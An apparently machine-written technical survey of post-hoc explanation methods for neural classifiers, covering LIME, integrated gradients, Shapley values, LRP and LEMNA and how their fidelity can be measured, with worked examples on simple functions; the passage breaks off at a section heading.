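# Explaining deep learning classifiers on sequential and non-linear inputs: fidelity metrics and their limits

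## Classifiers, explanations and what fidelity means

A deep learning classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input may be a photograph, a film review, a patient's hospital record or the machine code of a program, and there may be as few as two classes, such as malicious and harmless. A trained network has so many numerical weights that nobody can tell by inspecting them why it gave a particular input a particular label. Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained classifier and one input, and compute which parts of the input led to the classification. Fidelity, also called faithfulness in many papers, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does on that input.

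Several kinds of user depend on the fidelity of explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions clinicians who want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, developers looking for the feature that misled a model, and lenders in the United States, who must by law give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. An explanation with low fidelity would point any of them to the wrong cause. Yet researchers have no agreed way to measure fidelity, and the measures in use can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

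### The classifier as a function

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function $f$. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns one probability for each class. In an image the features are pixel values. In a text, each word becomes a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The network usually computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$ first, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

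$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

An explanation can concern the score of a class or its probability. Explanations of the two can differ because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which scores class $c$ as $S_c = w_c^\top x + b_c$. Each feature adds its weight times its value to the score, whatever the other features are, so the weights serve as an explanation. In a deep network, the score is a non-linear function of the input, and features can interact, meaning that the effect of one on the output changes with the value of another. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, raising $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is zero and a large effect when $x_2$ is large,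 so no single weight describes the effect of $x_1$.

### Types of network

The multilayer perceptron is the general-purpose design. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function.

In a convolutional network, a neuron receives input only from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, and the same learned filters slide across the whole input. Pooling layers then summarise each region, for instance by keeping only its largest value. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an eight-layer network that maps a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to probabilities over 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks also work on sequences. *Evaluating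 Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) examines one that searches the bytecode of Android applications for malicious patterns.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The best-known version is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose equations Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, set out. At step $t$ the network combines the current element $x_t$ with the previous state $h_{t-1}$ to compute some candidate content $g_t$ and three "gates", $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It then updates its memory $c_t$ and its state $h_t$:

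$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory passes into the state. The state after the last element goes into the softmax.

Because of these multiplications, one element's effect depends on the others. Earlier words help set the input gate, which scales the current word's contribution, and later words can erase that contribution through the forget gate. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a restaurant review. A linear classifier they trained on the same reviews gives "favorite" a strongly positive weight, in the 93rd percentile, but the phrase as a whole is negative.

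The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, dispenses with recurrence and relies on a mechanism called self-attention. As *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) presents it, the output at position $n$ is a weighted sum over the whole sequence,

$$y_n = \sum_{n'} x_{n'} A_{n',n},$$

and the network computes the weights $A$ from the sequence itself. Replacing one word therefore changes that word's own term in the sum and can also change the weight on every other word. Distance matters less than in older designs: any position has direct access to any other, whereas recurrent and convolutional networks may need two or more steps, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) points out. The attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, but they are a doubtful one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,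 summarise earlier work in which quite different attention weights produced nearly identical predictions.

### Attributions and how to compute them

Most post-hoc explanations are attributions, which are lists of numbers $r = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$ with one entry per feature. A positive entry means the feature counted towards the class, and a negative entry means it counted against the class. For text, most methods sum the values over each word's embedding to get one value per word. Black-box methods only query the classifier with chosen inputs, while white-box methods also use its gradients or weights.

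The gradient is the oldest white-box method in common use. Simonyan and colleagues begin with the linear classifier, where the size of a weight gives the importance of a pixel, and then approximate a deep network near the given image by a linear function. The slopes of that approximation are the partial derivatives

$$r_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i},$$

which a single backward pass through the network delivers. (Their saliency maps use the absolute values; a common variant multiplies each derivative by $x_i$.) The trouble is that a derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for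 an output that depends on nothing else.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar{g}_i, \qquad \bar{g}_i = \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

where $g_i(\alpha)$ is the slope of $f$ in the direction of feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$.

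In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the feature receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives each feature one half, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

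Occlusion needs no gradients. One replaces a feature, or a patch of features, with some neutral replacement value and records the drop in output:

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. For text, the usual replacement is a vector of zeros. This method, called occlusion, tests each feature with all the others in place, so it can miss redundant evidence. If either of two words in a review is enough for a negative classification, removing only one changes nothing, and both score zero.

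Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a prediction among features. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$r_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

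which is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins the others in a random order. Each of the two redundant words above would now receive half the credit. The exact sum runs over all subsets, and beyond about 20 features it is generally too expensive. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's black-box approximation, queries the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression, with weights chosen so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The user still has to decide what an "absent" feature looks like.

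Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output neuron's relevance is the prediction itself, and each neuron $j$ passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

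$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Conservation alone does not settle the answer, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge, since many different sharing rules satisfy it.

This freedom is clear in the gates of an LSTM, because the formula above covers sums but not products. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compare a signal-takes-all rule, which assigns all the relevance to the signal, with rules that split it between the signal and the gate, either equally or in proportion. They trained small LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. LRP with the signal-takes-all rule, occlusion, and gradient times input all gave relevances that correlated perfectly with the two numbers. But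 addition is a linear task, so this result provides little evidence of how the methods handle interactions.

A few small functions show how much depends on that. The values below come from the formulas above, with zero as the baseline or replacement value. LRP is omitted because its result depends on which network implements the function.

| Function and input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley values |
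|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)$ at $2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four methods agree on the linear function. On the minimum, they produce three different results, each with some justification. Integrated gradients credits only $x_1$, the smaller value, because it determines the output. The Shapley values divide the credit because neither feature alone can raise the output above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients and this example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

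### Senses of "linear"

"Linear" has at least three meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a method assumes. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its features.

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum fitted to imitate a classifier near one input. The classifier can be arbitrarily non-linear. Lundberg and Lee write such surrogates as $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The surrogate is linear in the $z_i$, which is a weaker condition than being linear in the feature values.

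Sundararajan and colleagues say that an attribution method satisfies "linearity" if its attributions for a network that computes $a f_1 + b f_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$. Integrated gradients has this property even when $f_1$ and $f_2$ are highly non-linear, so a method can satisfy linearity without treating the classifier as linear.

### Fidelity, plausibility and accuracy

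Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but wrong explanation with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. A system trained to imitate human explanations is likely to produce such explanations, because its training rewards plausibility and does not guarantee fidelity.

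An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the classifier works, so better decisions are not a test of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

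Fidelity is also separate from accuracy, which is how often the classifier's labels are correct. A high-fidelity explanation identifies what caused a prediction, even if the prediction is wrong or the causes are bad reasons for it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare an explanation with human annotations of the relevant evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights pixels on the leaf. A test that accepts only pixels inside a box around the butterfly would count this as an error, although the network may well use the leaf.

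Definitions of fidelity differ on whether an explanation should reflect a model's internal process or its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input. The two definitions can disagree when two networks return the same output for every input but compute it with different weights. If fidelity concerns behaviour, both networks should receive the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a requirement and argue that LRP violates it. Explanations of the two networks may differ and still be faithful if fidelity concerns the internal process. Most of the tests in use observe only outputs, which favours the behavioural definition.

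### Measuring fidelity without a right answer

An explanation cannot be checked against the true one, because nobody has the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Access to every weight does not solve the problem either. The minimum function above has no hidden parts, but it is still unclear which pair of numbers best summarises it.

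Substitutes for ground-truth attributions tend to bring in their own assumptions. Murdoch and colleagues compared word attributions for an LSTM with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same film reviews. Their own method reached a correlation of 0.76 and integrated gradients 0.72, while the other methods reached at most 0.51. Arras and colleagues rightly object that the linear model ignores word order and context, which the LSTM can use. An attribution that captured the LSTM's use of context would therefore score lower on this test.

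Experiments on the classifier itself avoid this mistake but are hard to interpret. When a test gave a poor result, Sundararajan and colleagues could not tell whether the altered data, the model or the attribution method was at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a short explanation of a complicated model always loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. They propose asking how much fidelity a method has, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it has fidelity.

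Researchers have developed four main ways of putting a number on it:

- The error of a surrogate is the gap between its outputs and the classifier's on inputs near the one in question.
- A removal test deletes or keeps the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how the output changes, at the risk of giving the classifier inputs unlike any in its training data.
- In a test with a planted ground truth, the experimenters put a known signal into the data or the model and check whether the explanation recovers it.
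- In a test of the response to a changed model, they randomise the classifier's weights or retrain it, and check whether the result is what a good explanation would lead one to expect.

Scores from any of these metrics mean little without a random baseline, an explanation that picks features by chance. Removal tests also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the "linearity assumption". A review with two redundant negative words violates this assumption, so deleting the top-ranked word leaves the prediction unchanged even if the ranking is correct.

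## LIME: explaining a non-linear classifier with a local linear model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it as a black-box method for any classifier. They use the term "local fidelity" for how accurately the surrogate imitates the classifier near the input.

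The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, which its accuracy did not reveal.

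### The procedure

To explain why a classifier $f$ calls a review $x$ positive, LIME goes through six steps:

1. Describe the review by on/off features, one for each distinct word. In the original all of them are on. For an image, each feature is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching it off turns the patch grey.
2. Make altered copies by choosing at random how many features to switch off, and then which ones. Switching off a word deletes every occurrence of it. The text version makes 5,000 copies by default.
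3. Query the classifier on each copy $z$ and record the probability $f(z)$ of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$, where $z'_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is on in the copy and 0 if it is off.
6. Report the coefficients $w_j$ as the attribution.

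The fit in step 5 minimises the weighted squared error

$$L = \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

and may use at most $K$ features, so that a person can take in the result. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose the $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then compute their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

They acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The natural score is the local R-squared,

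$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted mean of the classifier's outputs. It equals 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than a constant.

In practice, the score can be low. Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, computed an unweighted version for LIME. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.63 on six predictions by Google's Inception image network, and from 0.44 to 0.59 on six Chinese texts classified by a sentiment tool. For a photograph of an ocean liner, the network's probability was 0.97, but the surrogate's output was 1.24, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

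Ribeiro and colleagues tested fidelity differently, using classifiers whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, constraining them so that each prediction used at most ten words. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple classifiers. But the test did not measure the sizes or signs of the coefficients, and it included no deep network.

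### A worked example: AND, OR and XOR

Three functions of two on/off features show what a linear surrogate loses. AND is 1 only if both features are on, OR is 1 if at least one is on, and XOR is 1 if exactly one is on. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, with both features on. Suppose that after weighting, each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. When $p$ is near 1, the neighbourhood is narrow and most copies resemble the original, while at $p = 0.5$ all four combinations count equally.

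With independent features, the least-squares coefficient of the first feature is the average effect of switching it on:

$$w_1 = p\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] + (1-p)\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)].$$

For AND, switching on the first feature raises the output by 1 only if the second is on, so $w_1 = p$. For OR, it raises the output by 1 only if the second is off, so $w_1 = 1-p$. For XOR, it lowers the output by 1 if the second is on and raises it by 1 if the second is off, so $w_1 = 1-2p$. By symmetry, the second feature has the same coefficient.

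| Function | Each coefficient | At $p=0.5$ | $R^2$ | At $p=0.8$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $p$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.89 |
| OR | $1-p$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 |
| XOR | $1-2p$ | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.6, −0.6 | 0.53 |

At $p = 0.5$, AND and OR have the same explanation and the same score, although removing one word from the input changes the AND classifier's prediction but not the OR classifier's. The intercepts $w_0$ of the two surrogates differ ($-0.25$ and $0.25$), but an attribution doesn't include the intercept. XOR depends on both features, yet both get zero weight. In that case, the R-squared of 0 at least indicates that the surrogate has failed.

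At $p = 0.8$ the functions and the input are the same as before, yet every coefficient and every score has changed. The scores of AND and OR are now far apart, at 0.89 and 0.33, which suggests that the surrogate fits AND much better. In fact it fits both equally well. The identity

$$z_1 z_2 = p z_1 + p z_2 - p^2 + (z_1 - p)(z_2 - p)$$

splits AND into its linear surrogate and a remainder, the last term, that no linear function can reduce. Since OR is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, its remainder is the same apart from the sign. The mean squared error is $p^2(1-p)^2$ in both cases, or 0.0256 at $p = 0.8$. The R-squared divides this error by the variance of the classifier's output, and OR hardly varies, because it equals 1 on 96% of the weighted copies. A low R-squared can therefore mean that the surrogate is poor or that the classifier's output barely changes in the neighbourhood.

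The example assumes that the features are on or off independently. In LIME's text version they are not, because LIME first draws the number of deletions, and words tend to disappear together. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the values that the coefficients approach in that version as the number of copies grows. For a classifier that outputs 1 only if $k$ particular words are all present, their formulas imply that in a long text, with a very wide kernel, each of those words gets a coefficient of about

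$$\frac{6}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

This is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three, while all other words get values near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations, so OR again gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per word, and XOR gets $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. At the default kernel width, the formulas give about 0.63 for AND, 0.37 for OR and $-0.27$ for XOR. The ambiguity at $p = 0.5$ is a real property of LIME with a wide kernel. The default width reduces it, but the explanation still depends on the neighbourhood.

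Mardaoui and Garreau regard their results as reassuring because the words that a simple classifier uses stand out from the rest. One of their examples returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a wide kernel, the approximation above gives "food" a coefficient of 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each. These coefficients put the right words in a sensible order, but they don't show that "about" and "everything" affect the output only when they appear together and "food" is absent.

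### Choosing the kernel width

In the text version, the weight of a copy depends only on the fraction $t$ of the distinct words that LIME has deleted:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width in Mardaoui and Garreau's notation and 0.25 is the default. By this formula, a review that has lost half of its words still has a weight of 0.50. In a long text, any given word is present in only about 70% of the weighted copies. "Local" in this setting includes a great many badly mutilated reviews.

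Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and consider the default unsatisfactory. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The sign can also change for a two-word function such as $z_1 + z_2 - 1.5\,z_1z_2$. In the independent setting, each of its coefficients is $1 - 1.5p$, which is negative in narrow neighbourhoods and positive once $p$ drops below two thirds. Each sign correctly describes an average effect over a different set of copies.

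The kernel width can distort an explanation even if the function is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME for tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers such as a customer's age and income. This version divides each feature's range into boxes, four by default, and a feature counts as "on" if its value in the altered copy falls in the same box as the original value. They proved that, for a linear function, each coefficient is proportional to the corresponding partial derivative, so features that don't affect the function's output get a coefficient near zero. But the factor of proportionality depends on the kernel width and on where the original value lies in its box.

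They illustrate this with $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight further features that have no effect. At a width of 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero. They also found that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the function's, however many copies LIME uses. Because the function is linear, these faults come from the boxes and the weights. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a follow-up on the default software, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) confirmed that LIME behaves well on linear functions but found misleading artefacts for models that partition the input space, such as decision trees.

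A narrower kernel does not solve the problem. In the tabular version, a very narrow kernel leaves only copies in which every feature is on, and a regression on identical inputs can fit only a constant. The default software also adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the weighted loss. As the kernel narrows, the weights $\pi$ shrink while the penalty stays the same, so the penalty eventually pulls all the coefficients towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that the penalty is negligible for text at the usual settings.

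Narrow kernels also need more copies for a stable result, at least in theory. In Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee, the number of copies required grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, a factor of about $10^{69}$ at the default width. *GLIME* (2023) proves a guarantee with a factor of $2^{4d}$ for $d$ features. These are worst-case bounds, and in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments 5,000 copies were enough to closely match the predicted coefficients.

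### LIME and gradients

If the features are continuous, altered copies can be made by adding a little random noise to the original instead of deleting features. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied this variant, which they call C-LIME. It draws copies $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then fits a linear function to the outputs without weighting the copies or adding a penalty. They compared it with SmoothGrad, a white-box method that averages the gradient over the same noisy copies.

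The two methods give the same explanation on average. The least-squares slope for feature $i$ is the covariance of $a_i$ with the output, divided by the variance of $a_i$. A result called Stein's lemma states that for normally distributed noise this ratio equals the average partial derivative:

$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right].$$

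The formula for $w_1$ in the worked example is the counterpart for on/off features, using the effect of switching a feature on instead of the derivative. In experiments with small two-layer networks, Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 noisy copies were enough for the two methods to converge. For smooth models, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when LIME greys out image patches, its coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch.

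Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this idea to eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They show that each one fits a linear function to the classifier, and that the methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. The plain gradient uses vanishingly small noise, integrated gradients scales the whole input down towards zero, and LIME switches features off. On this account, methods disagree because they approximate the classifier in different places.

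Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\delta$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least $\delta$. This bound is trivial for a linear classifier, where $\delta$ is zero, but for a strongly non-linear one, an explanation can be called best only for a specified neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey therefore include the distribution of altered copies in their checklist of choices that a study should report.

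The theorem also affects how explanations are scored. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should leave the output almost unchanged. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when those features were set to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when a little noise was added instead. In each test, the best methods were those whose own neighbourhood resembled the changes made to the features.

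### Smooth functions at a small scale

A linear model can closely approximate a differentiable non-linear classifier if the neighbourhood is small enough. If the classifier's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a linear function that matches its value and gradient at the input has an error of at most $\beta r^2/2$ at distance $r$. With $\beta = 2$, the error is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1. A ReLU network is even better suited to this approximation because it is exactly linear in a region around almost every input.

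This argument is correct, and C-LIME with a small $\sigma$ puts it into practice. Its weakness is that the size of the linear region is unknown. With $\beta = 200$ the distance above shrinks to 0.01, and a ReLU network's gradient can jump as soon as the input crosses into the next region. An explanation may then be faithful only to changes too small to matter to anyone. Stability may suffer as well. Agarwal and colleagues bound how fast the explanation can change as the input moves, and their bound is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so halving the scale of the noise doubles it. (This is a worst case, and on one of their data sets smaller noise gave stable explanations with fewer copies.)

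In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, latest revision November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a user can infer from a local explanation if they know a class of functions that the classifier belongs to and its prediction at $x$. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction at $x$ alone would have allowed. It proves that the gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size. One can bend any such function in a tiny region around $x$ to give it any gradient within that limit, without changing its predictions on a given finite sample. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast it can change, which is the role of $\beta$ in the argument above.

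The definition is easy to satisfy, since an explanation only has to rule out some behaviour in a minute region, but the gradient does not satisfy it unless the user knows something about the curvature. The theorem does not cover LIME directly, because LIME queries the classifier at a distance from the input and so gathers some evidence about the surroundings. The theorem means that the appeal to smoothness is incomplete until someone has measured how smooth the classifier is, not that gradients are wrong. Günther and colleagues recommend publishing such information with the explanation.

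### Words and bytes

The defence has a more basic problem with sequences of words or bytes, because these inputs can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes one word, and it can have a large effect because words change each other's meaning, as in "used to be my favorite". In machine code, bytes with close numerical values needn't have similar meanings. On x86 processors, the byte 116 begins a short jump that the program takes if two values are equal, and the byte 117 begins one that it takes if they differ.

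LIME's smallest possible neighbourhood contains the original text and the $d$ copies that each lack one word. The linear surrogate has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, so it can fit these $d+1$ outputs perfectly for any classifier. Its coefficients are then the occlusion scores, which at $(1,1)$ are 1 and 1 for AND, 0 and 0 for OR, and $-1$ and $-1$ for XOR. For a smooth function, a good fit at a small scale reflects a property of the function, but here the number of parameters guarantees the fit, so it gives no evidence about how words combine. Interactions become visible only in copies that lack at least two words, where a linear surrogate can fail to match the classifier.

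A network's output often varies smoothly with its word embeddings, so C-LIME could add a little noise to the embeddings, and the argument from calculus would apply again. But the noisy vectors would match no word in the vocabulary and would be out-of-distribution inputs. The resulting slopes would describe how the network responds to these vectors, whereas a user normally wants to know what would happen if the text contained different words.

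On/off features also hide how the classifier responds to other values. A byte has 256 possible values, and LIME compares only two of them, the actual value and its replacement. If the classifier gives the same output for both, the coefficient is zero, even if most of the other 254 values would change the prediction. Han and colleagues make the same point with a sine wave that is zero at both the input and the replacement value. They conclude that none of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, and that LIME is appropriate if the features are truly binary. The presence or absence of a word is such a feature if the user is interested in deletions. Even then, LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single coefficient, so its surrogate cannot show that "not" matters in one sentence and is irrelevant in another.

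### Surrogates with interactions

An obvious remedy is to make the surrogate richer by adding the product $z_1z_2$ as a third term. In the worked example, the coefficients of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1z_2$ are then 0, 0 and 1 for AND; 1, 1 and $-1$ for OR; and 1, 1 and $-2$ for XOR. The R-squared is 1 in all three cases. Neither the coefficients nor the R-squared depends on $p$, as long as all four combinations of $z_1$ and $z_2$ occur among the copies.

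The number of pair coefficients rises quickly with the length of the input. A review with 35 distinct words has 595 pairs, and a text with 200 has 19,900, about four times the default number of copies. Recurrent networks and transformers can also combine three or more words, which pairs do not cover. The explanation no longer gives one number per word, so a reader has to weigh a word's own coefficient against those of all its pairs.

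Shi and colleagues used a more flexible surrogate, support vector regression with a kernel function, which can fit curved surfaces. LEMNA, a method for machine code developed after LIME, also aims to relax the assumption of local linearity. Shi and colleagues also changed the sampling so that neighbouring image patches or grammatically related words are kept or removed together. Their method, LEDSNA, had an R-squared of 0.87 to 0.997 on the six Chinese texts where LIME had 0.44 to 0.59. In a larger test on 1,000 texts, LEDSNA had the higher R-squared on 98.4% of them.

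The improvement is large, but some of it may have little to do with fidelity. LEDSNA and LIME draw different copies, and the worked example shows that the choice of copies alone can change the R-squared of one function from 0.67 to 0.33. A flexible surrogate can also fit the copies it was trained on without predicting new ones, and Shi and colleagues describe no separate test set. Han and colleagues raise the same concern about LIME, whose implementations, as far as they know, do not hold back any copies for testing. For text, Shi and colleagues used a regression with a Gaussian kernel, which attaches its weights to the sampled copies rather than to words, and they do not explain how they turn these weights into one coefficient per word.

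## LEMNA: a non-linear surrogate for recurrent networks that read machine code

Like LIME, LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) fits a surrogate to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input, but its surrogate is a mixture of several linear regressions. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) developed it for computer security. They argue that an explanation of a photograph can still be useful if it is slightly wrong at the edges of an object, but a single wrongly highlighted byte in a program may lead an analyst to misread the code.

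### The two classifiers

The first classifier finds where functions start in a compiled program. Programmers divide source code into functions, but the compiled program is one long run of bytes with no markers between functions, and analysts must locate the functions before they can study the code. The classifier is a bidirectional recurrent network that takes up to 200 bytes at a time and labels each one as a function start or not. It reads the bytes both forwards and backwards, so each label can depend on what comes before and after that byte.

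Guo and colleagues trained four such networks on a data set of 2,200 x86 programs, with one network for each compiler optimisation level from O0 to O3. At higher levels the compiler rearranges the code more, and functions look less alike. Each network found at least 98.8% of the function starts in the test data, and at least 98.5% of the starts it reported were real.

The second classifier is a multilayer perceptron that detects malicious PDF files with 98.6% accuracy. Its input is 135 hand-designed features, such as the number of JavaScript markers in the file, each set to 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise. These features have no natural order, so the PDF classifier is a test of whether LEMNA also works on inputs that aren't sequences.

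### Two objections to LIME

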